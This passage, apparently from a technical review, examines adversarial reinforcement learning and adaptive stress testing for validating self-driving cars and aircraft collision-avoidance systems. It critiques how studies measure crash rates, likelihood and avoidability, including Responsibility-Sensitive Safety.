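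If training episodes ended at a crash, that could also have discouraged the collision-seeking adversary from crashing. It would have earned 5 points for the crash and nothing afterwards, whereas driving on at a speed of 20 would have earned 2 points per step. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a long run of such steps is worth close to 200 points, so an adversary with this reward should learn to avoid crashes. It is unclear from the paper whether episodes did end this way, but anyone who builds a similar reward should check.

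The collision-seeking adversary may also have needed more training. Its reward kept fluctuating until training ended, while the off-road adversary's reward settled about halfway through its 101 training episodes. Sharif and Marijan trained one adversary per reward, so chance variation in training could also explain some of the difference.

### What the drivers learned

Retraining with the off-road adversary also seems to have worked better. Afterward, the drivers' collision rates fell from 0.55 and 0.40 to 0.08 and 0.07. After retraining with the collision-seeking adversary, the rates rose from 0.19 and 0.10 to 0.26 and 0.39.

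Sharif and Marijan's explanation is that the off-road adversary keeps enough distance for a crash to be avoidable, so the drivers can practise crossing the junction around it. The collision-seeking adversary hits them, and they mostly cannot recover. This makes sense because PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected in that situation. If the adversary hits the car whatever the car does, no action turns out better than another, and the driver learns nothing about avoiding crashes.

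However, retraining with the off-road adversary barely changed when the drivers first collided, which was after 15.2 and 14.2 seconds instead of 13.8 and 14.5. Sharif and Marijan say that these drivers recovered after the first crash and then drove on safely. If so, the retraining taught them what to do after a crash but had little effect on whether they crashed. Alternatively, most episodes may no longer have had a crash, and the few remaining crashes may still have come at around 14 seconds. The paper does not give the number of episodes with at least one collision, which would show which explanation is right.

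With the collision-seeking adversary, the two measures disagree in the other direction. After retraining, the first crash came much later, at 92.1 and 113.5 seconds, even though the collision rates rose. Sharif and Marijan report that these drivers slowed down during retraining after colliding with other cars. Slower cars take longer to reach each other, so the later crashes may be due more to low speed than to better avoidance. The study includes no speed data for any driver.

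The results also don't establish which adversary was more useful for retraining, because each retrained pair of drivers was tested only against the adversary it had trained with. The first driver's rates of 0.08 and 0.26 therefore come from tests against different opponents. Comparing the two kinds of retraining would require testing both pairs against both adversaries, and preferably against another that neither pair had met.

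Some of the improvement may come from extra training rather than from the adversary. Retraining added 306 episodes of driving to the original 610, and both retrained pairs stayed on the road better than the original drivers had without an adversary.

| Off-road error rate | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original drivers, no adversary | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Retrained and tested with the collision-seeking adversary | 0.04 | 0.21 |
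| Retrained and tested with the off-road adversary | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The two adversaries drove so differently that the simplest explanation for this shared improvement is that the drivers needed more practice. Retraining a third pair for 306 episodes without an adversary, then testing it against both, would have shown how much practice alone helps.

### Hostile or merely unfamiliar?

The study's main comparison has a similar gap, because adding the adversary also raised the number of cars at the junction from two to three. The drivers had never seen a car come out of the side road, so even a well-driven third car might have confused them. A test with a harmless third car would have been easy to add, and without it nobody can tell how much of the rise from 0 to 0.55 came from the way the adversary drove.

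Another experiment by the same researchers suggests that a change in traffic can make learned drivers perform much worse even when no one is hostile. In the final version of their comparison of six learning algorithms, Sharif and Marijan trained camera-based drivers in five CARLA settings: a straight road, a three-way junction, a four-way junction, a roundabout and a merge. Each driver trained among other learning drivers and a few cars controlled by the simulator. They then tested each driver in the same kind of traffic and on an empty road, for 50 episodes of 5,000 steps.

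A3C and TD3 did best overall. A3C has several copies of a driver gather experience in parallel. TD3 modifies DDPG, the algorithm Behzadan and Munir used for their adversary, so that it overestimates the value of actions less. In traffic, the TD3 driver hit no vehicles or pedestrians in any of the five settings, though it drove slowly. The A3C driver hit other vehicles only at the four-way junction, at a rate of 0.1.

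At the roundabout, only some of the drivers that coped with traffic did better on an empty road, though one would expect all of them to.

| Algorithm | Object collisions, in traffic | Object collisions, alone | Off-road errors, in traffic | Off-road errors, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| A3C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| IMPALA | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| DQN | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
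| DDPG | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| TD3 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Removing the other cars raised the TD3 driver's rate of collisions with roadside objects from 0 to 0.59. The off-road adversary had only a slightly larger effect on the first MAD-ARL driver, whose object-collision rate rose from 0.02 to 0.65. Sharif and Marijan do not explain why TD3 got worse. The driver may have learned to use the cars around it as a guide to where the road goes, or the slower pace of traffic may have kept it from hitting objects. A camera-based policy can fail badly just because the scene differs from the ones it trained on, and MAD-ARL's extra car changed the scene as well as adding a bad driver.

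The comparison gives another reason to be careful with MAD-ARL, which used PPO for its drivers. The PPO driver in the comparison had an object-collision rate of 0.9 in traffic at the three-way junction. The MAD-ARL drivers had rates of 0.02 and 0.04 at the same type of junction on the same CARLA map, with no other traffic. The tests differ in length and traffic, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, a driver's score evidently depends a great deal on details of the set-up other than the adversary.

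The attacker scores in the previous section come from an earlier version of the comparison, which also trained adversaries with the same algorithms. According to its abstract, PPO, IMPALA, DDPG and TD3 were effective at exposing failures. The final version omits the adversaries, so this ranking of attackers should carry little weight.

### Adding a harmless car

Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, had already run the control that MAD-ARL lacks. The car he tested did not learn. It followed a path recorded from a human driver and moved away from the nearest car whenever that car came within a set distance. Wachi trained the other car in several ways, including simply as a good driver. Both cars drove on a two-lane, one-way coastal road in Microsoft's AirSim simulator.

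For the adversarial versions, Wachi wanted crashes that a developer could learn from. Two cars colliding because one of them aimed at the other is not very instructive. He therefore gave the adversary a driving reward of its own, for staying near the middle of the road and keeping up its speed, and added a reward for the tested car's failure:

r = r_own + α · r_failure

The factor α sets how much the tested car's failure counts. An adversary that rams the tested car loses some of its own driving reward, so it does better if it can drive normally and still make the tested car fail.

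| How the other car trained | Tested car failed | Other car failed |
|---|---|---|
| To drive well | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Only to make the tested car fail | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Both rewards, simple version | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both rewards, full method | 78.1% | 2.8% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 test episodes. The tested car failed 3.4% of the time near a well-behaved car and 78.1% of the time near the full adversary, so the presence of another car alone cannot explain the failures. The adversary failed about as rarely as the well-behaved car. In one example, it made the tested car hit a rock without touching anything itself. It presumably steered the tested car by coming close to it, as in Behzadan and Munir's trajectory manipulation.

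The simple version of the adversary had both rewards but barely did more harm than the well-behaved car. The failure reward came only at the end of an episode, and the tested car seldom failed, so the adversary had few examples to learn from and no information about which of its actions had mattered. A tester who had stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the tested car was nearly safe. Wachi's full method spreads the reward over the episode in proportion to exp(−β · distance), where β is a positive constant, so that most of it goes to actions taken close to the tested car. This change alone raised the failure rate from 5.4% to 42.3%. The method also stores failed and successful episodes in separate memories and draws on both during training, so that the rare failures aren't lost among the successes.

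A further component reruns each failed episode with some of the adversaries removed, to see which ones caused the failure. With only one adversary there is none to remove, yet adding this component raised the failure rate from 42.3% to 65.6%. Perhaps the rerun filters out failures caused only by the random noise in the adversary's actions during training. Or perhaps the two training runs differed by chance, which is hard to rule out because Wachi reports no measure of spread.

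Wachi's results do not settle what happened in MAD-ARL. His tested car followed a rule that reacts to distance, so it could not show one of the effects in question, confusion caused by an odd camera image. He also counts arriving very late as a failure, and the table does not separate delays from accidents, so some of the 78.1% may be cases where the adversary got the tested car stuck or held it up.

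### A familiar situation with a different driver

Kuutti and colleagues' experiment provides a different control. An adversary drives ahead of a car that has learned to follow. Both of the followers tested had trained behind a lead car, so following one was not new to them. Both had also passed an ordinary test of 10 simulated hours, with no reported collisions. That test included emergency manoeuvres, and its lead car had the same braking and acceleration limits as the adversary. The follower that had learned by imitation appeared to be the safer of the two in that test.

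The adversary reversed that ranking. In 50,000 episodes with each follower, across all speed ranges, it caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation-trained follower and 16 with the reinforcement-trained one. The imitation-trained follower crashed hundreds of times per training run even when the adversary kept to the speeds at which both followers had trained, so unfamiliar speeds cannot fully explain its crashes.

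The researchers also found the flaw behind the crashes. Both followers try to stay two seconds behind the car in front, measured by time headway, which is the gap divided by the follower's own speed. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 50 metres, for example, the headway is 2.5 seconds. The imitation-trained follower speeds up whenever the headway is above two seconds, even if the car ahead is braking and already much slower. Adversaries learned to open a gap, wait until the follower was accelerating hard to close it, and then brake as hard as their limits allowed.

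The adversary learned different tactics in different training runs. In one, it kept speeding up and slowing down until the follower accelerated hard toward it. In another, it first slowed both cars to a low speed, then pulled away and waited for the follower to chase it. Each run tended to settle on a single tactic, so repeating the training exposes more ways the follower can fail.

The contrast with the ordinary test is weaker than it looks, however, because that test stopped at 10 hours. The adversary's first collision with the imitation-trained follower came on average between episodes 245 and 1,031, depending on the speed range. At up to five minutes per episode, that is roughly 20 to 86 hours of driving. The ordinary test might also have produced a collision if it had run that long. But the adversary clearly made collisions more frequent. The imitation-trained follower crashed in 22%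 of episodes across all of the adversary's training, including the early episodes before the adversary had learned anything, which gives a developer plenty of recordings to work from.

### Meeting the same adversary again

In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2025), Srinivasan, Paras and Bera followed much the same sequence as MAD-ARL on a simulated four-lane highway. They trained a driver with PPO among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, trained an adversary against it with TD3, and then trained a new PPO driver among such adversaries. The drivers receive the positions and velocities of five nearby vehicles instead of camera images. They can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing.

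Their adversary's reward is tidier than the ones in MAD-ARL:

- 1 if only the tested car collides
- 0.5 if both cars collide
- −1 if only the adversary collides
- 0 otherwise

The reward favours crashes that leave the adversary unharmed, but the adversary also earns reward for ramming the tested car. An adversary that is sure it can hit the car will try for a crash that leaves it unharmed only if it expects to succeed more than half the time, even if a failed attempt carries no penalty. Srinivasan and colleagues also describe a personal reward for keeping to its own path, as in Wachi's method, but the total reward they give for the adversary includes only the four crash outcomes.

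The original driver earned less reward when the adversary was present. On average over 100 runs on a three-lane highway, the driver trained among adversaries earned more reward and lasted longer than the original. These results are in the same direction as the more favorable half of MAD-ARL's results.

Neither measure shows how the new driver managed it. The reward per step is 0.5 for accelerating or holding top speed and 0.3 for staying in the right-hand lane, with a penalty of 1 for a collision. A slow car that stays in the right-hand lane for 40 steps earns 12 points, while a fast car in the same lane that crashes after 14 steps earns 10.2 after the penalty. A driver could score higher and last longer by going slowly, as some of the MAD-ARL drivers learned to do. Average speeds and a count of collisions, as in MAD-ARL, would help to tell caution from skill.

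Srinivasan and colleagues also tested the new driver against the kind of adversary it had trained with. A driver can learn the habits of one opponent, and Littman's soccer players show that success against known opponents may be a poor guide to performance against a new one. The obvious check is to freeze the retrained driver and train a new adversary against it for at least as many episodes as the first one had. If the new adversary finds crashes as quickly as the old one did, the retraining has protected the driver against only one line of attack.

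Neither MAD-ARL nor Srinivasan and colleagues took that step, but *Investigating Adversarial Policy Learning for Robust Agents in Automated Driving Highway Simulations* (2024) builds it into the training. Each round first trains the adversary to disrupt the current driver, then trains the driver to overcome the weaknesses the attack exposed. From the second round on, the adversary therefore trains against a driver that has already adapted to it.

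## How likely are the crashes that an adversary finds?

Kuutti and colleagues' adversary caused the imitation-trained following car to crash in 22% of episodes. Ordinary drivers seldom try to make the car behind them crash, so the following car's crash rate in ordinary traffic could be far lower.

Write x for everything the other road users do during an episode, and P(x) for the probability that ordinary road users do it. Then

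worst case = max over x of P(crash | x)

crash rate = Σₓ P(x) · P(crash | x).

Unlike the worst case, the crash rate depends on P(x), the probability of situation x. Suppose one car always crashes when a lorry reverses towards it on a motorway, which happens on one trip in a billion. Another always crashes when the car ahead brakes hard on a wet road, which happens on one trip in ten thousand. Both cars have a worst-case crash probability of 1, and a good adversary would find both failures, but the second car crashes 100,000 times as often.

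An unrestricted adversary can make nearly any car crash, so nearly every car has a worst case of 1. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. To find out which failures matter, a tester has to account for P(x), the probability of each scenario.

### Searching for the most likely failure

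In adaptive stress testing, the method that Lee and colleagues describe, the adversary still earns a reward for a failure but pays for every improbable event on the way to it. It chooses all the chance events in the simulator, which may include gusts of wind, sensor errors and the movements of other road users. A model written by experts or fitted to data gives the probability p(xₜ | sₜ) of each choice xₜ in state sₜ. The reward is

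- R_E if the episode ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one
- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every earlier step.

R_E is a fixed bonus of zero or more. The miss distance d measures how close the episode came to a failure, and it guides the search as the distance term does in Behzadan and Munir's reward. The logarithm is zero for an event that is certain to happen and becomes more negative as the event becomes less probable.

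Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities:

log p(x₀ | s₀) + log p(x₁ | s₁) + … = log [p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · …].

The product on the right is the likelihood of the whole path, so among the paths that end in a failure, the one with the highest return is the most likely.

Suppose a car crashes if a lorry drops its load in front of it, which has a probability of 0.000001. Suppose it also crashes if three independent events happen together, each with a probability of 0.05: a pedestrian steps out, a parked van hides the pedestrian, and a sensor reading arrives late. The three events have a combined probability of 0.05³ = 0.000125, so the second crash is 125 times as likely as the first. It also gives the adversary a higher score, because the log probabilities of its three events add up to −9.0, while the lorry scores log 0.000001, or −13.8. An adversary rewarded only for crashing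 would get the same score for both.

Maximizing return no longer guarantees finding the most likely failure if the bonus R_E is too small. With R_E = 0, a failure with a log-likelihood of −40 scores −40, while a near miss with d = 20 and a log-likelihood of −10 scores −30, so the search would favor the near miss. Discounting also removes the guarantee, because it reduces the penalty for improbable events more the later they happen. Lee and colleagues therefore do not discount.

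Even a perfect search finds only the single most likely path to a crash. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that this path bounds the likelihood of failures, because no other failure is more likely. The bound applies to each failure separately, not to their total. If the car in the example could also crash in 1,000 other ways, each with a probability of 0.000001, those crashes together would be eight times as likely as the path the search returns. They also warn that the search can get stuck on a path that is better only than its neighbours, in which case there is no bound.

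### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the existing system, TCAS. Both systems warn pilots of a conflict with another aircraft and tell them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The study defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

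The researchers had ACAS X only as a compiled program, so they could not read or set its internal state. Their adversary chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. Replaying the same seeds recreates the same encounter, so the search could return to any earlier moment and try something else from there. The adversary used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of choices and returns more often to those that have scored well.

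The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found none. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble. In the three-aircraft encounters, for example, all the aircraft started on a circle and flew towards its centre. The 18% and 25% therefore don't measure how often near collisions happen in ordinary flight.

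The likelihood scores are probability densities, which can rank similar encounters but do not give the probability of an encounter or a collision on a real flight. In one three-aircraft failure, with a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, the aircraft sent each other conflicting messages about which should climb. All three were then told to follow the same climb rate, so they kept closing without gaining any vertical separation. In another, with a density of 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶, an aircraft was caught between one below it and one descending from above. Given the aircraft's starting positions, the first failure is far more likely than the second under the model. The developers already knew about the conflicting messages, and the teams behind both systems were working on the problem.

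A ranking like this depends on how accurate the probability model is. Some near collisions happened because one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think these are even rarer than the model implies, because real pilots get an earlier traffic alert and the simulator leaves out its effect. ACAS X could prevent these near collisions by intervening sooner, but pilots would then get more alerts on ordinary flights. To judge that trade-off, a designer needs some idea of how likely the sudden manoeuvre is.

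### Failures of one system but not the other

A developer replacing one system with another also wants to find failures that the old system avoided and the new one doesn't. Lee and colleagues' differential version of the search runs two copies of the simulator in parallel, one with the new system and one with the old system as a baseline, and gives both the same random seeds. At the end of a run, the adversary gains R_E if the new system fails and loses R_E if the baseline fails. It loses the miss distance if the new system avoids a failure and gains the miss distance if the baseline does. At every earlier step, it receives the log-likelihoods from both simulators.

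Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions for failures of ACAS X that TCAS avoided, keeping the ten best paths from each. Of the 27,000 paths, 28 from 10 starting positions ended in a near collision. When they searched instead for failures of TCAS that ACAS X avoided, they found 39 paths from 22 starting positions. They find it reassuring that these results agree with ordinary simulations, in which ACAS X had between 17% and 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS.

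The agreement is weaker evidence than the path counts suggest, because several paths from one starting position may be variations on the same failure. If both systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in twenty across 32 independent starting positions. The counts also weight every failure equally, however likely it is.

The differential search is more useful for showing why the systems differ. ACAS X gave 52% fewer alerts than TCAS in one large set of simulated encounters, partly because it waits longer before alerting. In some of the failures, an aircraft was climbing or descending so fast that the later alert left too little time to respond. The same approach could compare a new version of a driving policy with the old one and expose new faults that a lower average crash rate might hide.

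### A pedestrian at a crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the search to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car followed a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that stops for a pedestrian on the road but ignores anyone still on the pavement. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensor readings. The paper compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose these disturbances.

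| | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, near the road | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 2 m further back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Rewards closer to zero mean more ordinary behaviour. In the crash with a reward of −1.7, the pedestrian walks almost straight across and gets hit. Part of the gap in reward between tree search and deep learning comes from small sensor errors that tree search failed to remove from its paths. Without them, its rewards would be −71, −15 and −104, still worse than deep learning's in all three cases.

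Koren and colleagues write that deep learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did. Their figures support this for the first and third cases, but in the second it needed 43%. They also multiplied the average number of steps in a tree search by 100, to represent the steps needed for confidence in the result, and describe no such adjustment for deep learning. In the second case, a single tree search took 18,500 steps on average to find a collision, while deep learning took 800,000. Without the multiplication, deep learning still needed fewer steps in the other two cases, but by factors of about 6 and 16 instead of several hundred or more.

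The claim that deep learning found "more likely" failures also needs care, because the experiment did not use log-probabilities as its reward. Each step reduced the adversary's reward by log(1 + M), where M measures how far its action was from the expected one. For a single quantity, M is the number of standard deviations. Under the normal distribution that the researchers assumed, the log-likelihood falls by M²/2, so the two measures can rank failures differently. Ten accelerations of one standard deviation each reduce the reward by 10 × log 2 = 6.9 in total, while a single acceleration of ten standard deviations reduces it by only log 11 = 2.4. The adversary therefore gets a higher reward for the single violent acceleration, even though it lowers the log-likelihood by 50 and the ten small ones lower it by only 5.

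A developer may learn nothing from a crash, even a likely one. In the first and third cases, Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian, who turned towards the car. Only the second case revealed a fault in the car, which did not monitor the area beyond the kerb. They suggest searching only for collisions that the car is responsible for.

### Weighting crashes by their natural frequency

Adaptive stress testing can't give a crash rate, because it returns individual paths. Importance sampling can. The tester makes dangerous behaviour more common than it is in ordinary traffic, then reduces the weight of each crash to compensate. If q(x) is the probability of behaviour x in the test traffic, the estimate from n runs is

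P(crash) ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ P(crash | xᵢ) · W(xᵢ), where W(x) = P(x) / q(x).

If each run has a definite outcome, P(crash | xᵢ) is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight W is a product over time steps. Each factor is the probability in natural driving of what the other vehicles did at that step, divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose that in ordinary traffic, another driver cuts in front of the tested car in one run in a million, and half of these cut-ins lead to a crash. The tester raises the probability of a cut-in to 0.1. In 1,000 runs, there are then about 100 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.1 = 0.00001, so the estimated crash rate is

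50 × 0.00001 / 1,000 = 0.0000005.

This equals the true rate, which is half of 0.000001. Ordinary traffic would take about 100 million runs to produce 50 crashes.

The estimate is right on average only if the test traffic has some chance of producing every behaviour that could cause a crash in ordinary traffic. An adversary that always responds the same way to a given situation breaks this condition, so a tester cannot estimate the crash rate by weighting the crashes it causes afterwards.

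Even when the condition is met, an estimate from a limited number of runs can be poor. Suppose the car in the example also crashes in one run in a million for a reason unrelated to cut-ins, and the test traffic does not make these crashes more common. The true crash rate is then 0.0000015, but 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain no crash of this kind and will again give about 0.0000005, a third of the true rate. In rare cases, one such crash will occur with a weight of about 1.1 and push the estimate above 0.001. These rare overestimates bring the average over many repeated tests up to the true rate.

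### Traffic that learns when to be dangerous

The method therefore depends on choosing a good q. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to choose it. The vehicles around the tested car normally follow a model fitted to large datasets of recorded human driving. At each moment, a separate calculation finds the vehicle and manoeuvre that most threaten the tested car. The network then sets the probability, between 0.001 and 0.999, that this vehicle makes that manoeuvre, while the other vehicles keep following the model.

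The network's reward is zero for a run without a crash and negative for a run with one, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight. A large weight means that kind of crash is too rare in the test traffic, so avoiding large weights reduces the variance of the estimate.

Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because crashes are rare and most moments don't affect whether one happens. Feng and colleagues use "dense" reinforcement learning, which drops the time steps at which no manoeuvre would noticeably change the chance of a crash, joins the remaining ones and trains on those. They first tried this on a simpler task, in which the eight nearest vehicles learned only to make the tested car crash. Dense learning removed 99.3% of the steps and raised the crash rate, whereas the same algorithm did not improve when trained on all the steps.

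Missed failures were also a problem when the network learned from traffic that it controlled itself. The finished test underestimated the crash rate, because if the network never chose a dangerous manoeuvre, its training data couldn't show that the manoeuvre causes crashes. To avoid this, the training data was collected with a fixed rule that makes the threatening manoeuvre 1% of the time.

To measure the gain, they counted the runs needed to bring the margin of error down to 30% of the estimated crash rate.

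| Test | Natural traffic | Learned traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the last two tests, a real car drove on a track among virtual vehicles. The researchers replaced the usual traffic model with a simplified one for these tests, because the full method would still have required around 10,000 laps. So the larger ratios in these tests do not mean that the method works better with a real car.

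To check the method on the two-lane highway, they ran 234 million episodes in natural simulated traffic and 3.15 million in the learned traffic. The raw crash rate was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ in the natural traffic and about 20,000 times higher, 3.21 × 10⁻³, in the learned traffic. After weighting, the crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, as did the breakdown by crash type and the distribution of impact speeds. The same learned traffic also gave an accurate rate for a second simulated car without retraining, again with about a thousandth of the runs.

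This comparison is a good check for large errors, but not for small ones. A rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ over 234 million episodes comes to about 37 crashes, which gives a margin of error of roughly 27% at 90% confidence. The comparison could easily miss a 10% bias, and it is weaker still for individual types of crash. The researchers also did not check the results against real crash records. Both sides of the comparison use the same model of human driving, so an error in that model would affect both equally.

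### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Later work by several of the same researchers addresses some of these weaknesses. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a crash-rate test at Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban test track. The paper reports that its simulated natural traffic has realistic crash rates and a realistic mix of crash types, which is the link to the real world that the 2023 comparison lacked. The test also has a setting that controls how widely the traffic explores different manoeuvres. Wider exploration matters because the tester predicts which manoeuvres are dangerous using a simplified stand-in for the tested car, and the real car may have other weaknesses.

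*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the crash-rate test with a set of fixed scenarios, much like a driving-licence exam. One reason is that a study found that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If a car crashes in routine traffic, a test that mostly adds threatening manoeuvres may be slow to reveal it, like the test in the example that missed two thirds of the crashes. The fixed scenarios test routine driving directly, though they include only situations that someone thought to write down.

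### Where the probabilities come from

Both methods assume that the tester knows how likely each behaviour of the other road users is. In the cut-in example, if the tester assumes that drivers cut in once in a million runs but they actually do so once in 100,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and more simulation will not reveal the error. Rare behaviour is also the hardest to measure. Observing a one-in-a-million cut-in 100 times takes about 100 million recorded stretches of driving. Koren and colleagues chose their pedestrians' behaviour without measuring it. They set the spread of the accelerations to get pedestrians across the road with some sideways movement, and assumed that on average a pedestrian holds course whatever the car does.

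Both methods also assume that these probabilities do not shift in response to the tested car. Feng and colleagues' traffic does react within an episode, since a driver's next manoeuvre depends on the tested car's position and speed, but the rule that links the situation to the manoeuvre stays the same. That rule comes from recordings of people driving, so it would no longer hold if, for example, people learned that a cautious automated car always gives way and began cutting in front of it more often.

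With importance sampling, the tester can estimate how much such a change would matter without any new runs, by recalculating the weights of the same 1,000 runs with a different P(x). If cut-ins become ten times as common, each of the 50 crashes has a weight of 0.0001 instead of 0.00001, and the estimated crash rate rises to 0.000005. The tester still has to guess how people will change, and the recalculation becomes unreliable if they start doing things that the test traffic seldom did.

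## Which of these crashes could the tested car have avoided?

An unrestricted adversary can cause nearly any car to crash, so a raw collision rate includes both the tested car's mistakes and crashes that no driver could have avoided. Researchers have not always separated the two. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes a search method that counted any collision as critical, even though the pedestrian was responsible for some of the collisions it found.

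### Stopping in time

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when an obstacle appears in its lane. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before the brakes come on and 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres while braking, so it needs 35 metres to stop.

If the obstacle appears 40 metres ahead, the car can stop with 5 metres to spare, and a policy that hits it has made a mistake. If it appears at 30 metres, only 20 metres remain when the brakes come on, and the speed at impact is

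√(20² − 2 × 8 × 20) = √80 ≈ 8.9 m/s.

No car with these brakes and this reaction time can do better by braking alone.

In general, a crash is avoidable if some feasible policy would have prevented it from the same starting situation. A feasible policy stays within the limits of the car's brakes, tyres and reaction time, and uses only what the car could observe. Without the limit on observation, too many crashes would look avoidable in hindsight. For example, if an adversary swerves in from the left or the right at random, a car that always dodges right will escape some of the recorded crashes by luck.

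The verdict also depends on the starting point the tester chooses. A tester who starts the analysis when the obstacle appears will call the crash in the example unavoidable. Starting ten seconds earlier may lead to the conclusion that the car was going too fast, since at 18 m/s it would have needed only 29.25 metres to stop and the obstacle was 30 metres away. A late start leaves out any mistake that put the car in an inevitable collision state, where no manoeuvre can prevent a crash. But if the analysis starts so early that the car could have stayed parked, nearly every crash counts as avoidable.

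*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a crash as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds before impact, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The stopping distance assumes braking at 6.5 m/s² and a margin of 1.5 metres, with no reaction time. Taken literally, this rule could label even the crash at 30 metres avoidable, because the obstacle appears about 1.9 seconds before impact and the road is still clear at the start of the two-second window. The paper treats the label as only weak evidence of a fault that a developer could correct.

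Labeling crashes as avoidable or unavoidable, even roughly, can reverse a comparison between two drivers. Suppose driver A crashes in 40 of 100 episodes and driver B in 35, so B looks safer. If 30 of A's crashes and 10 of B's were unavoidable, A crashed in 10 of the 70 episodes it could have survived (14%), and B in 25 of 90 (28%). This can easily happen when each driver faces its own trained adversary, because an adversary that finds no weakness in a good driver may learn to ram it, so the better driver has more unavoidable crashes.

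### Avoidability and blame

Whether a car could have avoided a crash is a separate question from who was responsible for it. If another driver runs a red light, that driver may be legally to blame even though the tested car had plenty of room to stop. A car two metres behind a lorry may be unable to avoid a crash once the lorry brakes, but it should not have been following so closely.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, tried to express responsibility mathematically. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), was developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye and interprets the legal duty to take reasonable care when one could harm others. They point out that a car surrounded by motorway traffic cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it. RSS therefore requires only that a car never cause an accident and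 that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

The model formalises five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the first rule requires a gap of at least

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)).

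Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within stated limits, in which the front car brakes at its maximum, b_max, while the rear car accelerates at its maximum, a, during the response time and then brakes at its minimum, b_min. For a stationary obstacle, with a = 0 and b_min = 8, the formula gives the 35 metres in the earlier example.

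If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 6 and b_max = 8 m/s², the required gap is 22 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would vanish and the gap would grow to 47 metres. A larger b_max allows for harder braking by the front car, but it also requires the rear car to keep a longer gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameter values, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others.

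Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car never hits the one in front if it brakes as required whenever the gap becomes unsafe. The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max or reverses. It also does not cover the fifth rule, which requires a driver to avoid a crash even when someone else created the danger. A tester who applies only the distance formula may therefore clear a car that kept a proper gap but could have avoided the crash by steering.

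### Counting only improper driving

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, built RSS into the search for likely crashes. At each time step, their program checks whether the car is dangerously close to a pedestrian under the RSS formulas and, if so, whether it is responding properly. A crash counts as a failure only if the fraction of steps with an improper response exceeds a threshold the tester chooses.

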